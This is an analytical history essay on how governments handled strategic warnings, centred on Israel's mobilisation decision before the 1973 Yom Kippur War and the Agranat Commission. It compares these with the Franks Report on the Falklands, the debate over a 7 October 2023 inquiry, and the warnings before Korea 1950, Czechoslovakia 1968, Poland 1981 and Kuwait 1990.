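Zeira still doubted that there would be a war. Meir at first favoured a gradual call-up but moved towards Elazar's position. Shortly after nine, Elazar sent an aide to start mobilising two divisions, and at about 9.25 Meir approved his compromise. She said that if war came, it was better to be in proper shape "even if the world gets angry with us".

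Five hours and thirty-five minutes had passed since the call that woke Meir, more than half the time between that call and the attack. Some of the delay was avoidable. Dayan was willing to mobilise two divisions and the air force, so he and Elazar could have started with those and argued about the rest later.

Meir decided against a pre-emptive strike. Elazar wanted to bomb Syria's airfields at noon and its anti-aircraft missiles at three, so that by five his aircraft could attack the Syrian army freely. (Published translations of the minutes have him asking for 30 hours to destroy the missiles, which doesn't fit the rest of his timetable and is probably a mistake for three.) He argued that this would save many lives. Meir was tempted, but she expected Israel to need American weapons and diplomatic support. "If we strike first we won't get help from anybody," she said. Rabinovich writes that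 cloud over Syria would have prevented the strike anyway.

Some later accounts blame American pressure for Meir's refusal to strike first. The evidence in *US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2023) includes a warning that Kissinger gave an Israeli diplomat that day and Meir's remark to ministers that the Americans had ordered Israel not to strike first. But Kissinger was asleep in New York until about noon Israeli time, more than two hours after she had decided. Earlier pressure did affect her decision. Kissinger had advised two Israeli ambassadors in turn that their country must never appear to have started a war.

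At 10.15 Meir promised the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, that Israel would not attack first. At eleven Dayan asked Elazar when they could send the reservists home if nothing happened. The cabinet met around noon, and several ministers learned only then that war was likely. The sirens sounded just after Meir told them that it might begin at four. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* puts the attack at 1.50 p.m., while most accounts put it at two.

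### How many reservists Meir approved

According to Ynetnews, Dayan ended the morning meeting by saying that Elazar should call up the entire reserve force. Rabinovich writes that Meir approved only 100,000 to 120,000 men. Her statements that day support the lower figure. Within the hour, she told Keating that Israel had called up some reserves but was avoiding full mobilisation. In *The Yom Kippur War*, her broadcast to the nation that evening, she again described "a partial call-up".

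Meir had a diplomatic reason to make the call-up sound small, so these statements do not entirely settle the matter. But Dayan may have meant the whole force they had just agreed on, which would reconcile the accounts. Meir most probably approved 100,000 to 120,000 reservists, about twice what Dayan had proposed and a little over half of Elazar's first figure. Her limit mattered for less than five hours, because once the attack began, the radio broadcast call-up codes to the whole country.

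### What an earlier order could have changed

The first reservists were just reaching their bases when the war broke out, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Studies An Anthology*. The table shows estimates of what an earlier order would have achieved, based on the 48 hours ministers had been promised and Dayan's estimate at the morning meeting that the two divisions could assemble by evening and be ready for action the next morning.

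| Time of the order | Time before the attack | Probable state of the reserves at 2 p.m. on 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 October, 9.25 a.m. | 52½ hours | Most of the reserve army with its units |
| Friday 5 October, 9.25 a.m. | 28½ hours | Dayan's two divisions and the air force ready, the rest still assembling or on the road |
| Saturday 6 October, 5 a.m. | 9 hours | Many men at their bases, few units ready to fight |
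| Saturday 6 October, 9.25 a.m. (the actual order) | 4½ hours | The first men arriving |

An extra day to mobilise would have mattered most on the Golan. The main Syrian force broke through there during the first night and nearly reached the bridges over the Jordan against sparse Israeli forces. A reserve division already in place might well have stopped it. The benefit in Sinai is less certain. The single armoured division there lost most of its strength in twelve hours, partly because Egyptian infantry had effective new anti-tank missiles. Reinforcements would have faced the same weapons.

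After the war, Elazar and Dayan disagreed about whether earlier mobilisation would have changed its course. Elazar told a parliamentary committee that with timely mobilisation the war would have lasted three to six days. Dayan told newspaper editors that even with full mobilisation Israeli tanks and aircraft could not have got near the enemy. Each account supported the speaker's earlier position, since Elazar had asked for the larger call-up and Dayan had resisted it. Dayan was right that the army had misjudged Egyptian weapons and tactics, but his argument fits the Golan badly, because the immediate danger there was a shortage of troops.

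An earlier order could also have changed what Egypt did. Marwan reported that the Egyptians were surprised Israel had not responded to their preparations, and Sadat was counting partly on surprise. A visible call-up on Thursday might have led him to postpone again. If he had, many Israelis would probably have called the mobilization a second expensive false alarm within six months. But Meir testified that a call-up might have convinced the Arab armies that Israel was about to attack and that they had to strike first, according to The Jerusalem Post.

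### Did Zeira mislead them, or did they choose to wait?

The case against Zeira rests mainly on the listening devices. Elazar said he had asked Zeira twice that week whether all sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. Israel Galili, the minister closest to Meir, told the inquiry he had been "completely certain" that the devices were on. Both men therefore took the lack of warning from the devices as a sign that Egypt was not preparing for war. *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013) treats this confusion as the missing explanation for why Israel mobilised late despite having so much information. When asked why he had not consulted Elazar, Zeira replied that he did not usually refer decisions within his authority to his superiors.

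Nobody else corrected Zeira's estimate. Zamir regarded the Mossad as a collector of intelligence and left the estimate to Zeira. Zamir also admitted that, while officials argued about whether they were seeing an exercise or a war, he withheld information from Meir because he did not want to give her an incomplete report. The post of intelligence adviser to the prime minister was vacant. Dayan testified that he had never heard an estimate that contradicted Zeira's.

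Zeira later said he had a document showing that the devices ran for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until eleven on Friday morning, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis accepts this, and adds that the Egyptians sent the final order to attack on paper, in envelopes, because they knew Israel was listening. A former commander of the unit that operated the devices insists that this was a technical check, due to end by six on Friday morning, while Digli testified that the devices first came on at midnight that night. The dispute affects whether "Totally quiet" was true, but it matters less to the larger complaint, because on all these accounts the devices were off from Monday to Thursday afternoon, when Elazar and Galili believed they were on. Several intelligence veterans doubt that the devices would have revealed the attack even if they had been on.

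The case against the leaders is that they already had enough warning to act. By Friday, according to Israel State Archives (2014), Dayan, Elazar and even Zeira had begun to think that war was possible, perhaps on Yom Kippur. They did not call up the reserves because they trusted the regular army to hold until the reservists arrived. INSS identifies this as a misjudgement by both Elazar and Dayan. It was a military misjudgement that no spy could have corrected. Hacohen (2020), in *The Yom Kippur War*, argues that the army's commanders later dwelt on the intelligence failure because it drew attention away from how unready their own forces had been.

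The other serious reason to wait was fear of seeming to start the war. Israel needed American help within days, and its ambassador used Meir's restraint to argue that Washington owed it weapons. But a call-up was much less provocative than an air strike, and on Saturday Meir accepted the diplomatic risk of mobilising while refusing to strike first. She could have made the same distinction on Friday, when Dayan was opposing any mobilisation unless the Arabs struck first. Kipnis thinks that an approaching election and hopes for secret talks with Egypt influenced Meir and Dayan more than Zeira's estimates did.

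Saturday morning is the best test of the two explanations, because by then a source the leaders trusted had put the chance of war at 99%. Elazar asked for full mobilisation almost at once, and Meir approved most of what he wanted after a single meeting. If either had known earlier that the devices were off, or that most of the specialist analysts expected war, a call-up on Thursday or Friday would have been much more likely. Dayan's position hardly changed. Even with Marwan's report, he proposed mobilising little more than a quarter of Elazar's first figure, so Zeira's assurances cannot be the main explanation for his reluctance.

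Dayan later testified that nothing had prevented Elazar, the chief of staff, from calling up the reserves, and said, "He's not my driver." That is hard to accept about Saturday, when Elazar asked to call them up and Dayan refused. It is a fairer complaint about Friday, when Elazar told Meir that he still did not expect an attack. Meir had her own doubts that day, and the ministers had given her permission to mobilise, but Elazar had not asked her to use it. She later asked herself why she had not told the generals to call up the reserves.

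## Assigning responsibility afterwards: the Agranat Commission and other inquiries

On the second day of the war, Natan Peled, the minister in charge of immigration, asked Meir why the reserves had received their orders so late. She angrily asked him whether he wanted a commission of inquiry immediately. Six weeks later she agreed to one. The chief of staff and the head of military intelligence lost their posts because of its first report. The report found no personal fault in Dayan or Meir, but her government fell within ten days.

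### The commission and its evidence

The Israel State Archives publication *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* describes the cabinet's debates. On 18 November 1973 Meir proposed an official commission whose members the president of the Supreme Court would choose. Several ministers complained during the discussion that she had kept them uninformed. Moshe Kol, the tourism minister, had learned only at noon on Yom Kippur that war was likely, and asked whether the danger of war concerned "Tel Aviv residents only". Meir accused her critics of wanting to throw her and Dayan to the wolves, but promised to accept the commission's conclusions even if they went against her.

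Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, headed the commission. He chose as the other members his fellow judge Moshe Landau, the state comptroller Yitzhak Nebenzahl, and the former chiefs of staff Yigael Yadin and Haim Laskov. The cabinet asked them to examine the information about enemy intentions in the days before the war, what military and civilian bodies had concluded and decided from it, and how the army had prepared and fought until it contained the attack. In January the political scientist Shlomo Avineri wrote that Meir, Dayan and Galili had made policy between them and ignored the rest of the cabinet. Galili suggested that the commission examine this too, but nothing came of the suggestion.

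The commission heard 58 witnesses in 140 closed sessions before its first report. By the end, according to Center for Israel Education's *Full Agranat Report Released*, it had heard more than 90 and received written comments from 188 other people. The public saw little of the result. yom-kippur-1973.info's *The Agranat Commission* lists three reports:

- **1 April 1974:** about forty pages, published at once.
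- **10 July 1974:** 423 pages giving the reasons for the first report, of which the commission released six.
- **30 January 1975:** 1,511 pages, mainly on the first days of fighting, of which the public saw 42.

Most of the Agranat Commission's final report stayed secret until 1995, so for twenty years Israelis argued about who was to blame with access to fewer than a hundred pages.

### Findings on each person

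The Agranat Commission (1974) placed the main blame on military intelligence, the only body that assessed the likelihood of war for the government. Its officers had clung to the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft, and had explained away reports that contradicted this. The commission also found that Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had no grounds for promising the army enough notice for an orderly call-up. The table combines the commission's findings with the summaries that JTA published at the time.

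| Person | Finding | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeira, head of military intelligence | Held rigidly to the belief about Egypt, acted as final arbiter on intelligence and did not use every means of collection | Remove him from his post |
| Shalev, his deputy for research | Never departed from the same belief in his assessments | Remove him from military intelligence |
| Lieutenant Colonels Bendman and Gedalia, intelligence officers | Shared in the intelligence failure | Remove both |
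| General Shmuel Gonen, commander on the Egyptian front | Misjudged intelligence and deployed his forces badly | Suspend him during further investigation |
| Elazar, chief of staff | Personally responsible for misjudging the situation and for the army's lack of readiness | End his appointment |
| Dayan, defence minister | Had no duty to go beyond what the General Staff recommended | None |
| Meir, prime minister | Used her authority properly on the morning of 6 October | None |

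The commission held Elazar responsible even though the intelligence estimate he received was wrong. It thought he should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week, simply because the armies facing Israel were ready for battle and his own was not. By Friday morning he should have recommended an extensive one, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The army had also relied so heavily on Zeira's promise that it had no detailed plan for regular troops to hold both fronts alone.

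This standard was strict but sensible, and it matches General Tal's prewar argument that a needless call-up would do far less harm than being caught unready.

The commission praised Meir for deciding quickly on "full mobilization", although she had probably approved a smaller call-up.

### Why ministers met a different standard

The commission judged ministers only on what it called direct responsibility. It left politicians and voters to judge parliamentary responsibility, meaning whether a minister should resign because the organisation under him had failed. To judge Dayan's direct responsibility, it asked what conduct one could reasonably require of a defence minister, and decided that he could rely on the joint assessment of Zeira and Elazar.

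Critics wanted the commission to take account of Dayan's military experience. Agranat, who wrote this part of the report, replied that the duties of an office should not vary with the holder's talents. This is a fair rule, but it does not explain why relying on Zeira was reasonable for Dayan and inexcusable for Elazar. Agranat later conceded that the commission had applied two standards. It held the chief of staff to something close to strict liability, under which he answered for errors in his area even if he had taken reasonable care. The members hoped this would make his successors more vigilant. Agranat had a sleepless night over Elazar's dismissal, but signed because he wanted a unanimous report.

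The reasoning about Dayan also doesn't fit Saturday morning well. Even if he had no duty to go beyond the General Staff's recommendations, that morning he held out for much less than the chief of staff wanted.

The commission faulted Elazar for failing to recommend a call-up of the reserves, but a recommendation needs someone to accept or reject it. If a reasonable minister may always follow his generals' advice, then Dayan had the authority to act on a warning but no clear duty to judge it for himself. The commission did not say which politician, if any, should have raised the question of the reserves if Elazar did not.

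### The fall of the government

The cabinet met on 2 April to discuss the report. Haim Zadok, the justice minister, explained that the commission had declined to rule on Meir and Dayan's ministerial responsibility but had not absolved them of it. Yitzhak Rabin, a former chief of staff who had recently become labour minister, asked whether the cabinet could send the report back, because the commission had avoided the question of the government's responsibility. Zadok said it could not.

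Elazar then read out his letter of resignation, in which he rejected the findings against him one by one. He said the commission did not seem to have treated him and Dayan "according to the same criteria". In the letter, quoted in JTA's *Elazar an injustice has been done to me*, he argued that the commission had misunderstood their respective powers. He said Dayan had full operational authority before the war and saw every plan and decision, and that responsibility passed entirely to the chief of staff only in combat. Elazar also felt that he had not had a proper chance to defend himself. The commission had decided not to give officers the protections of a criminal trial because it thought those protections would have made the inquiry unworkable.

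Most newspapers agreed with him on the main point. *Davar*, the trade union federation's daily, wrote of "obvious discrimination" between the chief of staff and the minister. Demonstrators led by Motti Ashkenazi, a reserve officer, demanded that Meir and Dayan resign.

On 9 April Dayan asked Zadok whether parliamentary responsibility required him to resign, and offered to do so immediately if it clearly did. Zadok replied the next day that a minister answered for his ministry's failures, and that the cabinet could stand by him or suggest that he resign. It would normally support a minister who had carried out agreed policy, but he could not expect the same support if he or his ministry had acted incompetently. The ministers never discussed how this applied to Dayan, because Meir announced her own resignation that day, which brought down the government. She gave no reason for the timing. Her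 party was bitterly divided over Dayan, and she may have feared that the cabinet would reach a conclusion that left her no choice. Rabin became prime minister in June, with Shimon Peres as defence minister.

By February 1975, when the final report had again included no criticism of the political leaders, many Israelis believed that the commission had set out to protect them. JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment* (1975) reports that the commission was universally respected when Agranat chose its members.

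The best defence of the commission is that its restraint worked. Its five unelected members left the fate of an elected government to politicians, who faced intense public pressure, and the government fell within ten days. Agranat thought this restraint was right in principle. He pointed out that Abraham Lincoln had dismissed unsuccessful generals during the American Civil War while remaining president.

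The commission left the verdict on ministers to public opinion but gave voters little to judge by. Israel had held an election on 31 December 1973, before the first report, and Labor had won with Meir and Dayan still among its leaders. Afterwards the commission withheld nearly all its reasoning. In its final report it also accused journalists of breaking the law when they alleged bias and double standards, which was hard to reconcile with leaving the verdict to the public. The commission was entitled not to demand resignations, but it could have published a fuller account of what ministers had known and decided, as far as military secrecy allowed.

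### A law that did not define the decision-maker

The commission found that no law clearly divided authority over the army among the cabinet and prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of staff. It traced the confusion to David Ben-Gurion, who had been both prime minister and defence minister and was forceful enough that nobody needed a definition. It seemed clear to the members that the defence minister was not a "Super Chief of Staff" who directed operations. They thought the vagueness made the work less effective and legal responsibility harder to assign. There was also no rule about who could make security decisions if the whole cabinet could not meet.

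Even the cabinet's control of the army had to be inferred. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, the commission inferred it from a 1968 law that gave the cabinet every power not assigned elsewhere. Others inferred it from the 1948 order that had allowed the defence minister to set up the army. JTA's *Cabinet ministers studying report by Agranat Committee* reported that in 1975 the commission still could not find any law, regulation or instruction on ministerial responsibility.

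Israel's mobilisation decision is direct evidence that a country can assume someone has a duty to decide without ever assigning that duty. On 6 October everyone behaved as though Meir had to settle the dispute between Dayan and Elazar, and she did. The commission praised her for using the authority vested in her, but ministers had given her and Dayan explicit permission to mobilise only the day before, and nobody had given either of them a duty to consider mobilising.

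The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed Basic Law: The Military on 31 March 1976. The text, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, includes in its legal database, has only six short sections. The main provisions on command are these:

| Question | What the 1976 law provides |
|---|---|
| Who controls the army? | The government, with the defence minister in charge on its behalf |
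| Where does the chief of staff stand? | At the head of the military command, under the government's authority and subordinate to the defence minister |
| Who appoints him? | The government, on the defence minister's recommendation |
| What if the minister and the government disagree? | No provision |
| What is the prime minister's own role? | No provision |
| Who must decide on a warning or a call-up? | No provision |

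The law settled part of the argument between Elazar and Dayan, since a defence minister could no longer easily describe the chief of staff as outside his control. But it would have been little help on the morning of 6 October. Dayan could still have refused a full call-up as Elazar's superior, and the law itself would not have given Elazar a right to appeal to Meir. It also did not address the problem on Friday, when any of three people could have started the process and each could reasonably expect another to do it.

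### The Franks Report on the Falklands

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. A committee of six senior public figures under Lord Franks, four of them former cabinet ministers, examined how the British government had handled the dispute over the islands and reported in January 1983.

The committee found several warnings. In July 1981 the Joint Intelligence Committee's staff judged that Argentina might use force suddenly if it lost hope in negotiations. On 27 January 1982 Argentina demanded talks leading to recognition of its sovereignty within a year, and on 1 March it publicly claimed the right to choose another course if they failed. On 3 March Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, read a report of hostile comment in the Argentine press and called for contingency plans, but got no prompt reply.

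Two days later, officials told Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, that an earlier government had secretly sent two frigates and a submarine to the area in 1977. They did not recommend doing so again, and he did not order it. The Franks committee calculated that ships would have had to leave by about 5 March to arrive in time to deter an invasion on 2 April.

Nobody presented these signs together to ministers for a decision. The intelligence group for Latin America met 18 times between July 1981 and March 1982 but never discussed the Falklands. Assessment staff considered at least four times whether to update the July paper. In March they began a new version for a ministerial meeting on the 16th, but the meeting did not take place and they never finished the paper. The cabinet's defence committee first discussed the islands on 1 April, the day before the invasion.

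The Franks Report judged the intelligence machinery "too passive" and suggested that it might have given secret reports too much weight compared with diplomacy and the Argentine press. It called for the Joint Intelligence Committee to have a full-time, more independent chairman appointed by the prime minister. It also criticised ministers for announcing the withdrawal of HMS *Endurance*, the only naval ship regularly in the area, and said that a collective discussion in autumn 1981 would have been useful.

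The six members of the Franks Committee cleared the British government of blame for the Falklands invasion for two reasons. Argentina's military rulers had probably not ordered the invasion until 31 March or 1 April, so London could not have known of it earlier. And nobody could tell whether different British decisions would have changed what Argentina did. In their final paragraph, which Thatcher read to Parliament (Hansard 1983), the members wrote that they had no grounds for blaming her government for the invasion.

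The first reason concerns the date of the attack, which a strategic warning need not include. The July assessment had described the danger well enough for ministers to discuss whether to send a submarine. The second reason would excuse almost any official, since nobody can prove what an enemy would have done in other circumstances. The Agranat Commission had asked what Elazar's office required of him, without first proving that an earlier call-up would have prevented the war. By that standard, Carrington would have had to explain why he had not taken the dispute to his colleagues.

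Carrington and two of his junior ministers, Humphrey Atkins and Richard Luce, had resigned long before the report appeared. His successor, Francis Pym, told the Commons that if the report had existed on 3 April 1982 he would not have become foreign secretary (Hansard). The ministers had taken responsibility without an inquiry to force them, though Thatcher did not resign. Denis Healey, who spoke for the opposition on foreign affairs, still held her government responsible. MercoPress (2022) quotes a later description of the report as "a classic establishment job".

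### Do inquiries blame producers because their errors are in writing?

An analyst's mistake is usually preserved in a dated document, but a minister's failure to ask for a meeting may leave no record. Shalev, for example, testified that he had been willing to question the belief about Egypt, but the commission compared this with his department's documents and his recorded remarks, which never departed from that belief. Zeira's "lower than low" was also in the minutes, and such phrases look worse to readers who know that the attack came.

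Written records can also protect those who produce intelligence. The British assessment of July 1981 showed that analysts had identified the danger to the Falklands, and Grabo complained that agencies searched their old publications for passages like this. Inquiries do not need a document for every omission. The Franks committee worked out which meetings had not happened and counted the ones held without discussing the islands.

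The findings against Elazar and Gonen are the main difficulty for this explanation. Neither man produced intelligence assessments for the government, but Elazar lost his post and Gonen his command. Dayan's resistance to a larger call-up was also in the minutes, yet he kept his position until the government fell. In Israel, rank and the commission's self-imposed limits explain more than the survival of written records. The first inquiry into Pearl Harbor had a similar limit. The Franks committee could judge ministers and criticised some of their decisions, but its sharpest institutional criticism was of the intelligence machinery.

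These choices affect how people remember an attack. Madan's *The questions return to haunt us* argues that the Agranat report led the public to remember the 1973 war as mainly an intelligence failure, and that documents released much later contradict this view. An inquiry that leaves ministers' responsibility to others will produce more evidence about the people it does judge, so its report is weak proof that analysts, rather than leaders, were the main cause.

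### The dispute over 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed more than 1,200 people. Three years later, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry into the failures that allowed the attack. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister at the time, promised full accountability in October 2023. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) describes how he came to demand a panel divided between representatives of the coalition and the opposition. In July 2026, his coalition's bill for a six-member committee passed its first reading while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

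The election of 27 October 2026 gave neither side a clear majority, but supporters of a state commission had enough votes to start setting one up. Gadi Eisenkot, a former general whom the president had asked to form a government, had campaigned on creating one. His party's bill passed a preliminary reading on 25 November by 65 votes to 50, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The bill provides for a five-member commission and an interim report within a year. The commission would examine Netanyahu's role before the 7 October attack, and the bill rejects his Likud party's main demands on its scope and composition, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026).

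Miri Regev, a Likud minister, accused supporters of Eisenkot's bill of wanting to investigate soldiers rather than find the truth. In 1974 critics complained that the Agranat Commission had punished soldiers and spared politicians, which would be harder for a commission expressly instructed to examine a prime minister. Likud has reason to care who chooses the members, but independent appointment did not protect the Agranat Commission from accusations of bias. Its decision not to judge ministers' political responsibility did more to damage its reputation than the way its members were chosen. An inquiry under Eisenkot's bill could still apply the Agranat Commission's test of what a reasonable minister would have done on his generals' advice.

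The bill needed three more readings to become law. When the Knesset voted on 25 November, Netanyahu was still caretaker prime minister, and Eisenkot was negotiating with Likud about governing together.

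## How warnings failed when the decision-maker was absent, distracted or unwilling

When a leader fails to act on a warning, critics usually say that he was away, was busy or did not want to hear it. A deputy with authority can stand in for an absent leader, and a clearer warning may get through to a distracted one. Neither remedy helps if the leader has understood the warning and decided against acting.

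| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody entitled to decide could be reached, or nobody had the job of deciding | The official, or a deputy with authority, had the warning in time |
| Distracted | He received a clear warning but asked no questions, called no meeting and gave no reason | The warning was too vague to require a decision |
| Unwilling | He accepted that the danger was real, or avoided finding out, and still held back | He did not believe the warning, for reasons he could state |

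Disbelief is easily mistaken for unwillingness. An official who thinks the analyst is wrong may act once the evidence improves. Unwillingness can also be sound judgement, because a response may provoke a war or do more harm than the event it is meant to prevent. It helps to check whether the official took low-risk precautions. Someone with good reasons not to mobilise can still order more reconnaissance, keep an ambassador at his post or have a public statement drafted. If he does none of these, the risk of acting is a poor explanation for his inaction.

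### Korea, 1950

In early October 1950, American-led United Nations forces began crossing the 38th parallel into North Korea. According to *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen, 1988), the Joint Chiefs of Staff were willing to let General MacArthur go north if neither China nor the Soviet Union sent major forces or clearly threatened to. On 3 October the Indian ambassador in Beijing passed on such a threat from Zhou Enlai, the Chinese foreign minister. Nobody seems to have decided whether it breached the Joint Chiefs' condition. George Marshall, the defence secretary, had already told MacArthur to feel "unhampered" in his advance, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had told the press that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness".

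The usual verdict is that MacArthur and his staff were unwilling to listen. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, describes an unquestioned belief at MacArthur's Tokyo headquarters that no Asian army could stand up to American power. On 30 October his intelligence chief, General Charles Willoughby, flew to Korea to question 16 Chinese prisoners and pronounced them stragglers. According to Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*, Willoughby's office refused to confirm reports of thousands of Chinese troops in the country. The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate* quotes the charge that a policy-maker was determined to have intelligence support his preconceived views.

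Cohen argues that blaming one man distorts what happened, because analysts in Washington reached much the same conclusion for different reasons. They thought a large Chinese intervention would mean a world war, which Moscow did not want. Willoughby's staff in Tokyo relied on studies of the summer's fighting, which showed that air attacks had cut some North Korean divisions to a tenth of the supplies they needed. They assumed Chinese divisions would suffer in the same way. But the Chinese carried little heavy equipment, attacked at night and had no radios below regimental level for the Americans to intercept. They hid more than two-thirds of their force. American staff charts listed 12 Chinese divisions in Korea when there were 30.

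The CIA's written warnings were also weaker than a list of them suggests. On 8 September its analysts reported that China could intervene at any time and that its recent propaganda might be preparing the ground, but concluded that it would more probably send "volunteers" to serve in North Korean units. On 12 October President Truman received an estimate, agreed by all the agencies, that full-scale intervention was a continuing possibility but "not probable in 1950". Chinese armies began crossing the border within two days.

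In a secret review of its own performance, CIA (1955) found that officials had been fully informed of the danger, but that the tenor of the reports suggested it would not materialise. The agency had circulated about 40 items on Chinese intentions, usually with a comment attached, and had repeatedly discounted specific signs of preparation, so even an official open to warning could have read the reports and carried on as before. The October estimate made the problem worse, because once all the agencies had agreed to it, the CIA could not easily contradict it without a formal revision.

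Some analysts disagreed. Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's office for Chinese affairs, argued for three weeks in November that China had large aims. In Cohen's view, the best warnings came from Chinese Nationalists in Taiwan. The Americans understandably distrusted the Nationalists, because they wanted the United States to fear Beijing and sometimes repeated information that Tokyo had given them.

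By early November MacArthur had much better evidence. Chinese troops had nearly destroyed an American battalion, and Willoughby conceded on 5 November that they could mount a large counteroffensive. MacArthur told Washington that the Chinese already in Korea might force him to retreat, though he still did not expect full intervention. He responded by demanding and getting permission to bomb the bridges over the Yalu and by asking for the planned reduction of American forces to be suspended, but he went ahead with his final offensive.

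MacArthur could have halted on a defensible line, or stopped short of the border, as the Army's chief of staff proposed. Waiting carried a risk, because the Yalu would soon freeze and the Chinese would no longer need bridges. But finding out more would have taken little effort. The Chinese were sheltering in Korean villages, and Marine officers on the east coast learned far more from villagers than from their own patrols. The Eighth Army, which faced most of the Chinese force, made much less use of villagers' reports.

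MacArthur can fairly be called unwilling in November, when he recognised that he might have to retreat and kept advancing. The description is less fair for October, when the analysts in Washington were as reassuring as his own. A CIA historian told LAist that the agency had been giving strategic guidance, not tactical warning. But to decide whether to halt, MacArthur needed only a firmer judgement that the Chinese were coming in strength, not the date of the attack.

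### Czechoslovakia, 1968

From January 1968, Alexander Dubček's communist government relaxed censorship and party control in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet leaders feared that the reforms would spread. On 17 July, the CIA's estimators told Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, that Moscow might use force but that they could not predict what would trigger it. At the end of the month, Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at the border and seemed to settle their differences.

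CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence* recounts that, as military preparations continued in early August, analysts reported that the Soviet high command appeared ready to intervene in Czechoslovakia if political leaders wanted it to. An American satellite photographed the invasion force, including vehicles marked with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones, but the film did not reach analysts until after the invasion. Other sources had already shown that the troops were ready. By the CIA's account, Soviet leaders did not decide to invade until 18 August, so for about two weeks after their report, analysts had no decision to discover.

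When the troops crossed the border on the night of 20 August, many of the officials concerned were elsewhere. Time's *The Limits of Intelligence* reported that the under secretary of state was on holiday at Martha's Vineyard and the ambassador to Moscow was in Venice. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was defending the government's Vietnam policy before a Democratic Party committee. The ambassador had put off his holiday during the earlier tension, so he probably left believing the danger had passed.

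President Johnson was in Washington, and Helms told him that day that he expected an invasion. Soviet leaders had interrupted their August holidays for an urgent meeting in Moscow, which Helms and his analysts linked to the military alert. Johnson thought the meeting was about the talks on limiting nuclear weapons that the two governments were about to announce. Helms was right, though he had not known about the planned announcement. Grabo later urged policy officials to share such diplomatic exchanges with intelligence analysts, who could otherwise misread an adversary. In this case, the president misread the meeting even though he knew about the exchanges.

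Cryptologic Almanac's *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night* reports that Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and David McManis, an intelligence officer in the White House Situation Room, also thought an invasion was imminent but could not predict the date. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency issued no formal warning report because it had not yet developed a system for issuing them. A historian quoted in the article thought the agency's later system would almost certainly have produced one by 19 August. That would have given Johnson about a day's notice and a formal warning to respond to, but hardly any new military options.

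Grabo counted the invasion of Czechoslovakia among the events that no amount of warning could have changed. NATO had publicly promised not to interfere, and sending troops into a Warsaw Pact country would have risked a European war. Johnson could still have warned Moscow publicly, consulted the allies or called his ambassador back from Venice. These steps might not have saved Dubček, but they would have left the allies better prepared.

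President Johnson was available and had received a direct warning, so absence explains little here. Vietnam and the coming election were real distractions, but he had a specific reason for doubting Helms, and he wanted the arms talks to succeed. After the Soviet ambassador told him of the invasion of Czechoslovakia, he called an emergency meeting that same evening. He was right to be unwilling to use force, but he misread the Moscow meeting, and his hopes for the talks made that mistake easier.

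### Poland, 1981

Colonel Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish staff officer who helped plan martial law, spied for the CIA. His reports described how the government would suppress Solidarity, the independent trade union. The CIA smuggled him out of Poland in early November 1981. On 13 December General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the country's leader, declared martial law, and the authorities detained thousands of Solidarity's members.

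The CIA had shown Ryszard Kukliński's reports to only a small circle of officials to protect him. That was reasonable while he was in Warsaw, since a leak could have got him killed. After he escaped, the Polish authorities had good reason to assume that Washington knew their plans, so secrecy mattered much less. The Americans then had about five weeks in which they could have warned Solidarity, published the plans or threatened Jaruzelski with specific penalties.

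Nobody in the circle was responsible for choosing among these responses. The American warning system was used mainly to detect a Soviet invasion, and a government's plan to arrest its own citizens fell outside that task. A year earlier, when Kukliński had reported preparations for Soviet-led forces to enter Poland, President Carter had warned Moscow publicly and privately. Officials had known who should respond to an invasion threat and roughly what to say.

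Washington could have made a case for silence in 1981, because a public warning might have led to street fighting and brought in Soviet troops. Some officials could reasonably have regarded martial law as the lesser evil. The Polish government's spokesman later taunted Washington for having known the plans and failed to warn Solidarity. He had an obvious interest in dividing the union from its American friends, but the charge was awkward because no American official could point to a decision to stay silent. Unlike President Nixon in October 1973, the officials who read the intelligence were available, but none of them was obligated to decide what to do about it.

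### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, as the Cold War was ending. By then the United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, Charles Allen, as well as a formal scale of watch levels. The warnings were early and explicit, but they arrived alongside reassurances, some from the same agencies. The table draws mainly on a chronology of the DIA's work published by the Federation of American Scientists.

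| Date in 1990 | Warning | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | The DIA's senior officer for the Middle East writes that Iraqi activity near the border is "not a rehearsal"; the message goes to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | A DIA digest calls significant force against Kuwait unlikely |
| 24–25 July | The DIA tells policy officials that Iraq has enough forces in place to achieve its aims | A defence assessment calls military action unlikely, though Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days |
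| 26–27 July | DIA officers tell Kuwait's ambassador unequivocally that Iraq will invade | A DIA digest says tensions are subsiding; Kuwait partly stands down its army |
| 30–31 July | The Middle East officer writes that Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi leader, is not bluffing | King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt tell Washington that Saddam is only blustering |
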